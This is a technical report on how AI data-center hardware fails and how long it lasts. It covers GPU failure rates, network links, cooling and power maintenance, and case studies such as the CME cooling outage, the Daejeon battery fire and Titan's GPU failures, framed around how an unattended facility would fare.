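Delta provides a more direct test of the three-year limit. After almost two and a half years, its operators had replaced fewer than 1% of the A100s. Those GPUs ran cool and were busy 51% of the time, compared with the 60 to 70% that Tom's Hardware gives for AI data centers. Heavier use could make GPUs fail sooner, but it would have to raise the failure rate about a hundredfold for most of them to fail within three years.

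Old GPUs can also keep working for a second owner. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a chip that Nvidia launched years before the A100, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One failed GPU out of 128 is a failure rate of 0.8%, while the paper's figure of 6.25% counts all eight parts. One failure is too few for a precise rate, and the cluster had an advantage because the researchers had stress-tested the used GPUs and removed the unsuitable ones.

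Companies often retire GPUs that still work. Cao and colleagues estimate that a typical GPU spends about three years in its first data center, roughly until its warranty ends. Three years may therefore be about how long companies keep GPUs, though GPUs can run for far longer. A V100 cost $10,000 at launch and about $60 in March 2026. On one test with a 70-billion-parameter model, 128 V100s together produced about 1,500 tokens (pieces of text) per second, while eight new B200s produced 37,000.

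Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes how a new generation of chips comes out every 12 to 18 months and lowers the price of older ones.

A GPU also has a separate accounting life, which is the number of years over which a company spreads its purchase cost. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon lengthened this period for its servers from three years to four in 2020. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. It also reports the research firm Alpine Macro's reply that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast and that demand for older chips remains strong. This dispute is about how long a chip is worth its cost, not when it will break.

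Only a GPU's physical lifespan matters in a facility that nobody enters, because without deliveries of newer chips, an obsolete GPU is still worth running as long as there is power for it.

### Predicting failures

If monitoring software could predict a GPU's failure, it could move work off the GPU before it failed. Prediction works for some faults and hardly at all for others. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, trained a system called Falcon on records from a ByteDance cluster, including temperature, power draw and memory errors. They tested whether it could warn of four kinds of fault within the 48 hours before a repair ticket.

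| Fault | Faults predicted | Correct warnings | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 80% | 63% | 23 hours |
| Unknown power error | 70% | 22% | 36 hours |
| Failed replacement of a memory row | 42% | 61% | 22 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 33% | 67% | 17 hours |

Some of these percentages seem to rest on very few cases, perhaps as few as six for the uncorrected memory errors. ByteDance now uses a version of Falcon to warn of failed memory-row replacements. The company set it to give fewer but more reliable warnings, and 80% of them proved correct within two days.

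GPUs that fall off the bus give almost no warning. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines five such failures at a computing center in Göttingen, Germany. Temperature, power and other readings could look normal until the GPU disappeared from the monitoring data. Overheating tended to develop gradually, with a weak signal beforehand.

Lablup checked 751 metrics for warning signs before ten GPU failures and found none that worked for every type of fault. On the GPU it eventually replaced, the number of memory rows swapped for spares rose to 254 in 55 days, with most of the increase in about a week. All the underlying errors were correctable, and Nvidia tells operators they can ignore correctable errors. Tracking how fast these errors increased might have given an earlier warning.

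A correct prediction can save a job from crashing, but it doesn't save the GPU.

### Annual rates of permanent failure

The available data support three rough estimates of how many GPUs fail permanently each year.

| Estimate | GPUs lost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4% | Four of Delta's 448 A100s replaced in 895 days |
| Middle | 1% | Replacements among H100s, B200s and used V100s |
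| High | 9% | Every Llama 3 interruption from a faulty GPU or HBM counted as a dead GPU |

The middle estimate combines three small samples. Two of the 608 H100s died in 146 days, one of Lablup's 504 B200s in 55 days, and one of the 128 used V100s in a year, which give annual rates of 0.8%, 1.3% and 0.8%. Because only four GPUs died in total, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.3%, even if chance is the only source of error.

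The high estimate is almost certainly too high for GPUs in their first few years, because a reset clears many of the faults it is based on. IBM's server crashes suggest a rate between the middle and high estimates. If each crash meant one dead GPU, IBM would have lost about 3% of its GPUs a year.

None of the three estimates includes a rise in failures at the end of a GPU's life. The A100 data stop after two and a half years, and the used V100s had already passed a stress test. Cracked joints, electromigration and aging transistors should eventually raise the failure rate, but the field data don't show when.

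## Cables, switches and optical transceivers

A healthy GPU drops out of a job if it loses its connection to the others. In synchronous training, the slowest transfer of data between GPUs determines when the next step can start. A large cluster carries this data over hundreds of thousands of cables and plug-in modules. Many of their faults are easy to fix, but a person usually has to do it by hand.

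### Copper inside the rack, fiber between racks

Within a rack, GPUs exchange data as rapid changes in voltage on copper wires. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 72 GPUs with 18 links each, for a total of 1,296 links. Together they can carry 130 terabytes per second, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, count more than 5,000 copper cables in a 72-GPU rack, or about four per link, with a combined length of 3.2 kilometers. The cables contain no lasers or electronics, so little in them can wear out. But copper weakens faster signals more, and at 200 gigabits per second a plain copper cable reaches only about a meter.

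Between racks, data travels as light through glass fibers. A laser in the optical transceiver at one end produces the light, and the transceiver varies its brightness to represent the data. A detector in the transceiver at the other end turns the light back into an electrical signal. According to *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), one fiber carries about 100 gigabits per second, so an 800-gigabit link spreads its data over eight fibers in one cable.

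An optical link has more parts that can fail than a copper one, and *SHIFT* (2025) reports that transceivers fail more often than copper cables. It also cites figures from Alibaba, where optics caused 6.7% of training failures and network cards another 9.1%.

### Dirt, loose contacts and aging lasers

A link "flaps" when it drops and comes back, sometimes many times a day. Dirt on the end of a fiber is a common cause. The fiber's light-carrying core is thinner than a human hair, so a speck of dust can block much of the light. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft note that the effect of dirt often depends on temperature, humidity and vibration, so a dirty link can work normally for a while before it drops again. A transceiver module that is loose in its socket or has corroded contacts can also make a link flap. Lasers also dim with age, especially when they run hot, until the detector misreads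 too many bits. The module then needs replacing, because cleaning doesn't help.

Microsoft's technicians start with the easiest remedy. When a link first fails or flaps, a technician usually reseats the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the module and can restore the electrical contact. If the link fails again, a technician cleans the transceiver and the fiber ends and inspects every fiber in the cable. Next, the technician replaces the transceivers and then the cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks. If the link still doesn't work, the technician replaces the network card or the switch.

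Software can do some of this work. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes network errors that engineers cleared by restarting the network card or one of its ports, and others with the same symptom that required someone to clean or replace the transceiver. Microsoft has built prototype robots that clean fibers and reseat transceivers, but people still do most physical repairs.

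Those repairs usually take days, or hours if they are urgent, and they can cause new faults. When a technician moves cables aside to reach one transceiver, neighboring links can start to lose data. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in clusters run by OpenAI and Microsoft. A building with no technicians in it would at least avoid faults caused this way.

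### How many links fail

Alibaba has published failure rates from its production clusters, which Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, repeats. Each month, 0.057% of the links between servers and their first switch failed. So did 0.051% of the switches at that end of the link, known as top-of-rack switches. For 100,000 GPUs with one such link each, the expected number is

100,000 × 0.00057 = 57 failed links per month,

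or one about every 13 hours. With 32 GPUs to a switch, the cluster would have 3,125 top-of-rack switches and lose 1.6 of them a month. Links between switches would add to the total. A design that connects each network card to two switches would have twice as many server links and 114 failures a month, but a single failure would no longer cut off a GPU.

Meta's figures are of the same order of magnitude. Switches and cables caused the equivalent of about 120 interruptions a month per 100,000 GPUs in the Llama 3 run and nearly 50 in the 32,000-GPU job. Alibaba's rate implies that a link lasts 146 years on average, far longer than the five years assumed in the estimate that *MCCL* cites.

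If nobody repaired them, 57 failures a month would add up to 0.68% of the server links in a year. If each failure permanently cut off one GPU, the cluster would lose 0.68% of its GPUs a year to bad links, compared with a middle estimate of 1% to broken chips. If software retired the whole eight-GPU server each time, the loss would be about 5%. Both estimates of GPUs lost to bad links are upper limits, because some failed links would recover after a restart.

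Flaps are far more common than lasting failures, but estimates of their rate vary enormously. Borrill reproduces an industry projection that assumes each optical module averages 10 million hours between hard failures and 300,000 hours between flaps, or about 33 flaps per hard failure. With five modules per GPU, as in the projection's smallest cluster, 100,000 GPUs would have a flap every 36 minutes. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates ten flaps a minute in a cluster of about 64,000 GPUs, a worst-case rate based on real deployments. A small number of links that flap constantly could explain much of the difference.

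### Networks that tolerate bad links

A flap that lasts a fraction of a second can delay training. In Nvidia's simulations, the slowest data exchanges took 53% longer when the network needed 100 milliseconds to respond to a failed server link, and 260% longer when it needed 300. A longer fault can hang the communication software and stop the job. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) reports that link failures requiring manual work are becoming more frequent in large clusters.

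OpenAI and Microsoft have made their networks much less sensitive to such faults. They split each network card's 800-gigabit connection into four or eight smaller links to separate sets of switches, and spread the data over many paths. When one of eight links fails, the network card loses about 12% of its bandwidth, but the GPU keeps working. So many paths connect the switches that operators leave flapping links in service and repair them at low priority. Araujo and colleagues designed the system this way because small teams cannot fix individual faults fast enough.

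Switches also caused little trouble. During a training job on 75,000 GPUs, four switches in the second layer needed a reboot. One had stopped passing data while still appearing to work. Monitoring software detected the fault and rebooted the switch, which was back in service two minutes later. The job slowed only briefly.

Faults closer to the GPUs do more harm. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, one transceiver on a top-of-rack switch dropped its four links several times within a minute. Three of the four servers on those links were part of the job, and the whole job slowed by about 25% until the links recovered. The transceiver on each network card remains a single point of failure, because all of the card's smaller links pass through it. If it flaps, the connections fail and the job can't continue. Araujo and colleagues describe such events as rare.

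The operators' experience weakens the case that an unattended cluster would soon lose its network. Bad links between switches could accumulate for a long time before they limited the cluster's speed. But the operators still repaired links, so their experience doesn't show how the network would perform after years without repairs.

### Links that slow down

A link can also slow down without dropping, because of overheating, data errors in a network card or a weakening optical signal. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns due to congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, while those due to hardware faults could last much longer. Congestion ends when the traffic changes, whereas a fault such as a dirty fiber remains until someone fixes it.

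One slow link can slow down a whole group of GPUs. *MCCL* simulated 16 GPUs in two servers and cut the link speed of one GPU by 50%, 75% and 88%. Each time, the data exchange among all 16 slowed to the speed of that link. Rearranging the exchange around the slow link made it up to 7.1 times as fast, so software can recover much of the lost speed once it has found the slow link.

A slow connection can be difficult to detect. Borrill describes how a PCIe connection inside a server can fall back from 32 gigatransfers per second to 2.5, nearly 13 times slower, without reporting an error, so software has to check the speed regularly. IBM's experience suggests that a reset would fix most PCIe slowdowns, but it would not fix a dirty fiber or a dim laser.

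### The copper backplane in 72-GPU racks

In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, a cartridge of copper cables called the backplane connects the compute trays to the switch trays. Copper cables have no lasers and avoid the problem of dirt in optical links, and ServeTheHome describes them as more reliable than optics here. At the high speeds these cables run, however, signals in neighboring wires interfere with one another, and a slightly imperfect contact can corrupt data.

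TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*, citing the Financial Times, reports that technical problems disrupted production of the first of these racks, the GB200 NVL72, from the end of 2024 until suppliers fixed the problems. Problems continued after delivery. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reports that the backplane was still unreliable even after extensive testing under load, that the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor, and that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the racks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* reports that data errors in the backplane could take hours to isolate and fix, and that repairs took about ten times as long as on the previous generation.

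Nvidia recommends using 64 of the 72 GPUs for the main job and keeping eight as spares or for less important work. Reflection did this when it trained Beam. The 64 GPUs need only 16 of the 18 switch chips, so a technician can replace a switch tray, which holds two chips, without slowing the job. The spares help less if a backplane fault affects many links at once. Replacing the backplane cartridge probably means stopping the whole rack, because all the trays plug into it.

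By 2026, companies were training large models on this hardware. The 50,000-GPU job at OpenAI ran on GB200s, and Reflection trained Beam on the newer GB300s. The racks are usable at scale, but the OpenAI results concern the network between racks and don't include how often backplanes fail. In October 2026, SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a blog post from a company that sells scheduling software, still recommended using fewer servers in each rack and keeping the rest as spares to improve reliability.

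Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPUs use a second generation of the same rack. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes compute trays with no internal cables. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* reports Nvidia's claim that assembly and servicing are up to 18 times faster. The claim does not cover how often servicing is needed.

A later rack, Kyber, would replace the cables with a single rigid circuit board of 78 layers, nearly a square meter in size. A cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables. The board would leave fewer cables to work loose, but a technician couldn't replace a single bad wire inside it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the rack has been delayed because the board is difficult to manufacture. Nvidia responded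 that its roadmap was "intact" but gave no details.

### Optics built into the switch

Another way to reduce the number of small repairs is to remove the plug-in transceiver. In co-packaged optics, the parts that convert between electricity and light sit beside the switch chip, in the same package. The electrical signal then travels only a short distance, which saves power. Kohli and Teissier put the energy use at about 8 picojoules per bit, compared with 13.5 for a link with standard plug-in modules. Nvidia's first switches of this kind reached the cloud company Lambda in June 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda, Cutting 3kW Per Rack*).

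Early results on flapping are encouraging. Kohli and Teissier cite a test by Meta and Broadcom in which co-packaged optics ran for more than a million device-hours under stress without a flap. Ordinary modules, at their projected rate of one flap every 300,000 hours, would average about three flaps in such a test and would have only about a 4% chance of none. The test is too short to measure the rate of permanent failures. If those occur once in 10 million hours, a million hours would most likely include none.

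The drawback is that a technician can't unplug and replace a failed optical engine (the built-in converter). Replacing it can mean replacing the whole switch, which takes down all its links, 64 on a typical model with 800-gigabit ports. Nvidia and Broadcom reduce this problem by putting the lasers, the part most likely to age, in separate plug-in modules that can be replaced. Some designs also include spare lanes. The fibers still have connectors outside the package, which can get dirty.

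For an operator with technicians, co-packaged optics therefore means fewer repairs, but each one replaces a larger part. A building with no technicians has nobody to install replacements, so all that matters there is how often the optics fail and how many links each failure disables.

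## Cooling and power equipment inside the building

A fault in the cooling or power equipment can stop far more GPUs than a bad link, but such faults are rare. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues attributed only 2 of the 678 interruptions to cooling. But each interruption counts once, whether it stops one server or shuts down a whole hall. Even when grid power is steady, this equipment needs regular maintenance to keep such faults rare.

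### From the cold plate to the outside air

The metal plates on top of liquid-cooled GPUs, called cold plates, contain channels that are often about a tenth of a millimeter wide. The coolant is usually water with corrosion inhibitors and about 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze that also slows the growth of bacteria.

The coolant flows from the plates to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet that holds the pumps, filters and heat exchanger. Larger pumps move the building's own water between the CDU and the outdoor equipment. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water to cool the rest, while a dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes. A chiller works like a refrigerator and can make the water colder than the outside air.

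As coolant ages, its corrosion inhibitors run out, and metal particles or bacteria can block the narrow channels. Filters catch much of this debris until they clog. Seals harden and leak, and leaked coolant can destroy a circuit board because it conducts electricity. Pump bearings also wear out. A CDU usually has a second pump that takes over automatically, so the first pump failure may do no harm. If nobody replaces the broken pump, the next failure stops every rack the CDU serves.

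### From the switchgear to the rack

Switchgear is a set of large circuit breakers that distributes the incoming power and disconnects faulty sections. The power then goes to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to batteries as soon as the grid voltage drops. The batteries typically last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start and a transfer switch to connect them. Inside the rack, power shelves convert the electricity to the low-voltage direct current that servers use. Each shelf holds several plug-in power supplies, often including a spare.

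Most operators install more power equipment than their load requires. In a survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, 44% of operators most commonly used two complete sets of power equipment (2N), and another 40% used one unit more than the load requires (N+1). *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) notes that this redundancy only helps if operators also configure, maintain and test the equipment properly.

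### Routine maintenance

The table gives typical intervals, although manuals differ between manufacturers.

| Equipment | Routine work | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rack coolant | Test acidity, corrosion inhibitors and bacteria | 3 to 12 months |
| Coolant filters | Clean or replace | A few months, or when they start to clog |
| Hoses and seals | Check for leaks and hardened rubber | 6 to 12 months |
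| Pumps | Replace bearings and shaft seals | 3 to 10 years |
| Cooling towers | Clean, in addition to constant water treatment | About 6 months |
| Lead-acid batteries | Replace | 3 to 6 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Replace | 10 to 15 years |
| Backup generators | Run under load | 1 month |
| Backup generators | Change oil and filters, test the fuel | 1 year |

Standards bodies give firmer numbers for some of this work. NFPA 110, a US standard for emergency power systems, calls for inspecting each generator weekly, running it under load for at least 30 minutes every month, and testing its fuel at least once a year. IEEE 1188, a guide to sealed lead-acid batteries, recommends replacing a battery when its capacity falls to 80% of its rating. API 610, a standard for pumps in the oil industry, requires bearings with a rated life of at least 25,000 hours, or 2.9 years. About 10% of bearings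 fail before their rated life, and most last much longer.

Software can run a generator test without anyone present, but it cannot change the oil, and it could detect little about the condition of the fuel without lab tests.

Unplanned work comes on top of this schedule. CyrusOne's *Aurora, IL* (2025), a page of noise notices to neighbors, covers three buildings on a data-center campus near Chicago from April to October 2025. Grid disturbances twice caused the generators to start automatically, and they shut down within about ten minutes. But specialists also had to work on the power equipment at least five times.

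The longest of these episodes began on April 14, when staff found a fault in a main transformer. After a week of troubleshooting, they moved one hall onto nine backup generators. On April 25, technicians connected the hall to a different transformer as a temporary fix. Without their work, the hall would probably have run on diesel until the fuel ran out. The campus also had emergency electrical repairs on August 14 and more repairs on August 22.

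### How quickly GPUs overheat

If coolant stops flowing, a GPU has only the metal and liquid around it to absorb its heat. Published measurements for liquid-cooled racks are scarce, but a simple formula gives a rough idea of the time available:

t = C × ΔT / P

C is the heat needed to warm the material by one degree, ΔT is how far the temperature can rise, and P is the power. Half a kilogram of copper and 50 milliliters of water take about 400 joules per degree. If a 1,000-watt GPU starts 40°C below its limit, it has

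400 × 40 / 1,000 = 16 seconds.

The GPU then lowers its clock speed and, if that isn't enough, shuts itself down. This usually prevents permanent damage, so the hardware can run again once the coolant is flowing again.

If the pumps keep running but the outdoor equipment fails, the building's water can absorb heat for longer. Suppose a 10-megawatt hall has 100 tonnes of water that can safely warm by 15°C. Warming each tonne by one degree takes about 4.2 million joules, so the water can absorb the hall's heat for about ten and a half minutes. Software could extend this to nearly two hours by cutting the load to a tenth. That might be enough time to restart a chiller remotely, but it would not help if the chiller needed a mechanic and nobody could enter the building.

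A power fault can also stop the cooling. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describes how part of a UPS burned out at its data center and all the chillers and water pumps stopped. The center had three sets of this equipment, and the engineers did not yet know why none of them had kept running. As the room overheated, staff began shutting down computers. They then bypassed the faulty UPS, restored cooling and restarted the machines. With better controls, software might have done most of this, but someone would still have to repair the UPS before it could protect the computers again.

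### What causes most outages

Power problems are the most common cause of serious outages. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators about their most recent outage with a noticeable impact, and 56% of the 85 who answered named power as the main cause. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%. The 2025 figure was 45%, so the share may not have actually risen.

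In a separate Uptime survey, 39% of 129 respondents with power-related outages cited UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators. Operators install all three to protect against a loss of grid power. Uptime does not count grid failure as a cause, because the equipment on site should be able to handle it.

Among operators who had an outage, 89% said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Poor management includes skipped maintenance, which would be much more common in an empty building, so the figure does not show that removing people would prevent most outages. It also reflects operators' own judgment after the event.

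Staffed data centers are fairly reliable. Of 715 survey respondents, 53% had no outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years. The survey covers all kinds of data centers, most of them with much less power per rack than an AI hall, and it cannot show how long the equipment would have lasted without maintenance.

### Power swings in AI training

AI training puts unusual strain on power equipment. GPUs in a synchronous job calculate and wait in step, so a whole cluster's power draw can rise and fall within seconds or less. In August 2026, Malik reported on interviews with more than three dozen power experts in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. Almost all of them said the physical strain on the data centers was evident. One former Tesla executive said a one-gigawatt facility might briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts.

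Some operators install batteries to absorb these swings, but the Uptime Institute and others told Malik that the batteries sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. A battery wears a little each time it charges and discharges. If the load swings every five seconds, the battery goes through about 17,000 small cycles a day.

The swings also damage machines that generate power on site. Several people described broken cranks in small gas engines, and one said turbines at xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis had developed cracks. Malik reports that cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out early, but gives less detail. One person involved in financing said some data centers were running only about 80% of the time, or about 73 days of downtime a year.

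These reports don't give a failure rate. Many of the examples come from unnamed people, and some of the named experts sell equipment that smooths out power swings. But the reports suggest that the usual replacement intervals may be too long for equipment used in AI training, especially batteries.

Operators already reduce the strain with software that makes GPUs do useless calculations during pauses, which keeps their power draw steady but wastes electricity. Serving users should cause smaller swings than training, because separate copies of a model don't all start and stop together. Power equipment might therefore last longer in an unattended facility that only served models than in one that trained them.

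### The CME outage

In November 2025, a cooling failure at CyrusOne's Aurora campus stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. The site had more cooling equipment than it needed. The term "N+2" in the headline of de Wet (2025), *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, means two units more than necessary.

The trouble started on November 26, when staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Carrier Management (2025). The standard procedure included draining the towers, because water left in them can freeze, but the workers did not follow the procedure correctly. The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. CyrusOne first warned its customers at 4:19 the next morning. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours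 Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that the technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage.

CME said that the first attempts at repair eventually caused several chillers to fail, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The building never lost power. CyrusOne brought in senior engineers and extra cooling equipment to get the site running again. CME could have moved trading to a backup data center near New York, but it expected a short outage and decided to wait.

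People therefore caused the failure, made it worse and then fixed it. An empty building would have prevented the mistake but left nobody to drain the towers before the frost. Cold weather may have disabled six chillers at once at another Chicago data center when it was −8°F (−22°C). In *"Hypothetical" Datacenter Overheating* (2024), a forum discussion of that failure, the network engineer Bill Herrin suggested that extreme cold could make the refrigerant turn to liquid too early and damage equipment, but nobody in the discussion had confirmed the cause.

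Better automation might have prevented the CME outage. The building was about 20 years old, and industry executives told Bloomberg that it lacked basic automatic temperature controls and systems that could override human mistakes. Newer halls often have such controls, and halls with dry coolers have no tower water to drain. Operators are still wary of letting AI control cooling and power equipment. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 31% would let a trained AI system adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and only 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical or electrical equipment.

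### The battery fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon. All 709 government systems there stopped, and it took 95 days to restore them all.

Work to move Daejeon's lithium-ion batteries from the server rooms to the basement started the fire. Officials had decided on the move to prevent a fire, after a battery fire at another Korean data center in 2022. Some of the batteries were only 60 centimeters from running servers, according to Talib (2025), in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*.

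South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, reported in September 2026 that the winning contractors had illegally passed the work on, and that it ended up with two firms not registered to do electrical work. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that workers began dismantling the batteries without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends, and had no help from the manufacturer. The auditor concluded that sparks between two battery racks probably started the fire. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that police also found the workers had not properly discharged the batteries.

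Black smoke filled the room within three minutes of the first spark, and all 384 battery packs burned, according to Batteries News' *NIRS data center battery spark triggers chain explosions in Daejeon government compound*. The center's staff did not cut the room's power before firefighters arrived, and asked them not to use water because it might damage the computers.

국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's national AI strategy committee, gives a timeline of the fire and the recovery.

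| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| September 26, 8:15 p.m. | Fire starts in a fifth-floor server room |
| September 26, 11:02 p.m. | Power to that room is off |
| September 27, 2:50 to 6:20 a.m. | All other systems shut down |
| September 27, 6 p.m. | Fire is out |
| September 28, 5:30 a.m. | Cooling works again on floors two to four |
| September 28, 8 p.m. | Staff begin to restore systems |
| October 11 | Power returns to a neighboring room, after workers have removed the dust |
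| November 14 | 693 of 709 systems are running |
| December 30 | The last 16 are running at another site |

Most of the computers survived the fire. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* gives an early count of 96 systems destroyed and 551 shut down to protect them from heat. People had to repair the cooling, clean the rooms and reconnect the power before the surviving computers could run again. Without people in the building to do this work, the computers might have stayed off permanently.

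The batteries' age may also have mattered. Talib says they were 11 years old and that older cells are more likely to overheat uncontrollably. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*, people in the battery industry instead suspected a mistake during the work, because well-maintained UPS batteries have lasted about 15 years. The industry has an interest in that explanation, but the audit supports it. Both explanations could be true, since rough handling could have made cells overheat that age had already weakened.

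If nobody had entered the building, this fire would probably not have happened that night, but the old batteries would have stayed beside the servers and kept aging. Inspections don't reliably catch dangerous batteries. *불난 ESS 41곳, 검사는 모두 ‘합격’…13곳은 석 달 안에 불* (김, 2026) reports that all 41 Korean energy-storage sites that had caught fire since 2021 had passed their last inspection, 13 of them within three months before the fire. These sites are not data centers, and the risk of fire can't be calculated without knowing how many sites passed and never burned. Still, the figures suggest that the inspections missed many of the faults that led to fires.

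Six days after the Daejeon fire began, another broke out at 4:59 a.m. at a private data center in the same city. Officials suspected a UPS battery, according to The Korea Daily's *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon*. The fire service sent 62 people and 21 vehicles, and the fire was out in 39 minutes. A building that nobody could enter would have to rely on its own sprinklers or fire-suppression gas.

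## Failures that strike many machines at once

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause breaks many units at about the same time. A fire or a power failure stops many machines together because they share a building. Machines in different buildings can also fail together if they share a part, a design or software. The estimates of 0.4 to 9% a year for permanent GPU failures don't include this risk because they come from clusters with no known shared defect at the time.

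### The beta-factor model

Suppose a hall has four cooling pumps and needs only one of them. Each pump has a 10% chance of failing within a year, and nobody is there to repair it. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently, which they don't if all four have the same faulty seal.

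The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming devised in the 1970s for nuclear power plants. It splits each unit's failure rate r into two parts:

r = (1 − β)r + βr

The first part covers faults that affect one unit alone. The second covers causes that take out every unit at once, and β is their share of the total. Engineers often use values between 1% and 10%. With a β of 5%, the chance of losing all four pumps is roughly

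0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)^4 = 0.0051, or about 1 in 200.

That risk is 50 times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A fifth identical pump would cut the risk of all the pumps failing independently to 1 in 100,000 but leave the actual risk at about 1 in 200, so a pump of a different make would help more.

The model is too crude for a fleet of GPUs, because a shared defect rarely makes them all fail at once and is more likely to raise the whole fleet's failure rate. At 1% a year, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs loses about 1,000 annually, and chance alone rarely moves that number by more than 60 or so, so 1,200 spares should last the year if the rate holds. If there is a 5% chance that this GPU model has a hidden defect that raises the rate to 20%, the expected loss roughly doubles, but in the bad case the spares run out in three weeks. Buying more GPUs of the same model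 doesn't reduce this risk, since they would all have the defect.

### Titan's corroding resistors

The best-documented such failure happened on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per server. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's operation, including three rounds of major hardware rework.

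Titan had a shared fault before it entered full service. It completed only 92 to 93% of jobs in a 14-day series of stress tests, short of the required 95%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. The mixture of gold and tin in the solder on its circuit boards caused the fault.

After that, the GPUs failed only once every seven days, compared with the one failure a day that Oak Ridge had projected, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. Failures began to increase in July 2015, about two and a half years into Titan's operation. In the first two months of 2016, double-bit memory errors crashed 47 jobs, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, Titan lost 12 servers a day.

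The operators didn't know at first that the rising number of memory errors was a sign of failing GPUs. A healthy GPU can also have a double-bit error, so they removed a GPU only after it had several. This meant one failing GPU could crash several jobs before they removed it.

Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Titan's manufacturer, Cray, did not find the cause until late 2016. The fault was in a resistor, a tiny and very cheap part on the board that carried each GPU chip, and not in the chip itself. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the resistor was not of the anti-sulfur type. The small amounts of sulfur in ordinary air can react with the silver inside such a resistor to form silver sulfide. On Titan this eventually broke the circuit, and the GPU failed permanently. An electrical current through the resistor was enough to cause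 this, even if the GPU was not doing any work.

The resistor was hard to repair, so technicians had to replace the whole GPU module. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X. Oak Ridge had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500, or 51% of the total, by July, after more replacements were found or specially made. Nvidia used a model based on age, location and exposure to heat to choose which GPUs to replace. At the peak of the failures, the model predicted which GPUs would fail with more than 90% accuracy.

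The next table converts the figures from Zimmer and colleagues to annual rates.

| GPUs | Failures | Per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, first two years | 1 every 7 days | 0.3 |
| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 23 |
| 9,188 old GPUs, after the replacements | 5 a day | 20 |
| 9,500 new GPUs, after the replacements | 1 a day | 4 |

The rate rose about 80-fold between the first row and the second, although the rows may not count exactly the same events. At 23% a year, half of the GPUs would fail within three years. That is far worse than the estimates for newer GPUs, but an unattended machine would still have thousands of working GPUs for years. But the rate was still rising when the replacements began, so without them the GPUs might have failed faster than this.

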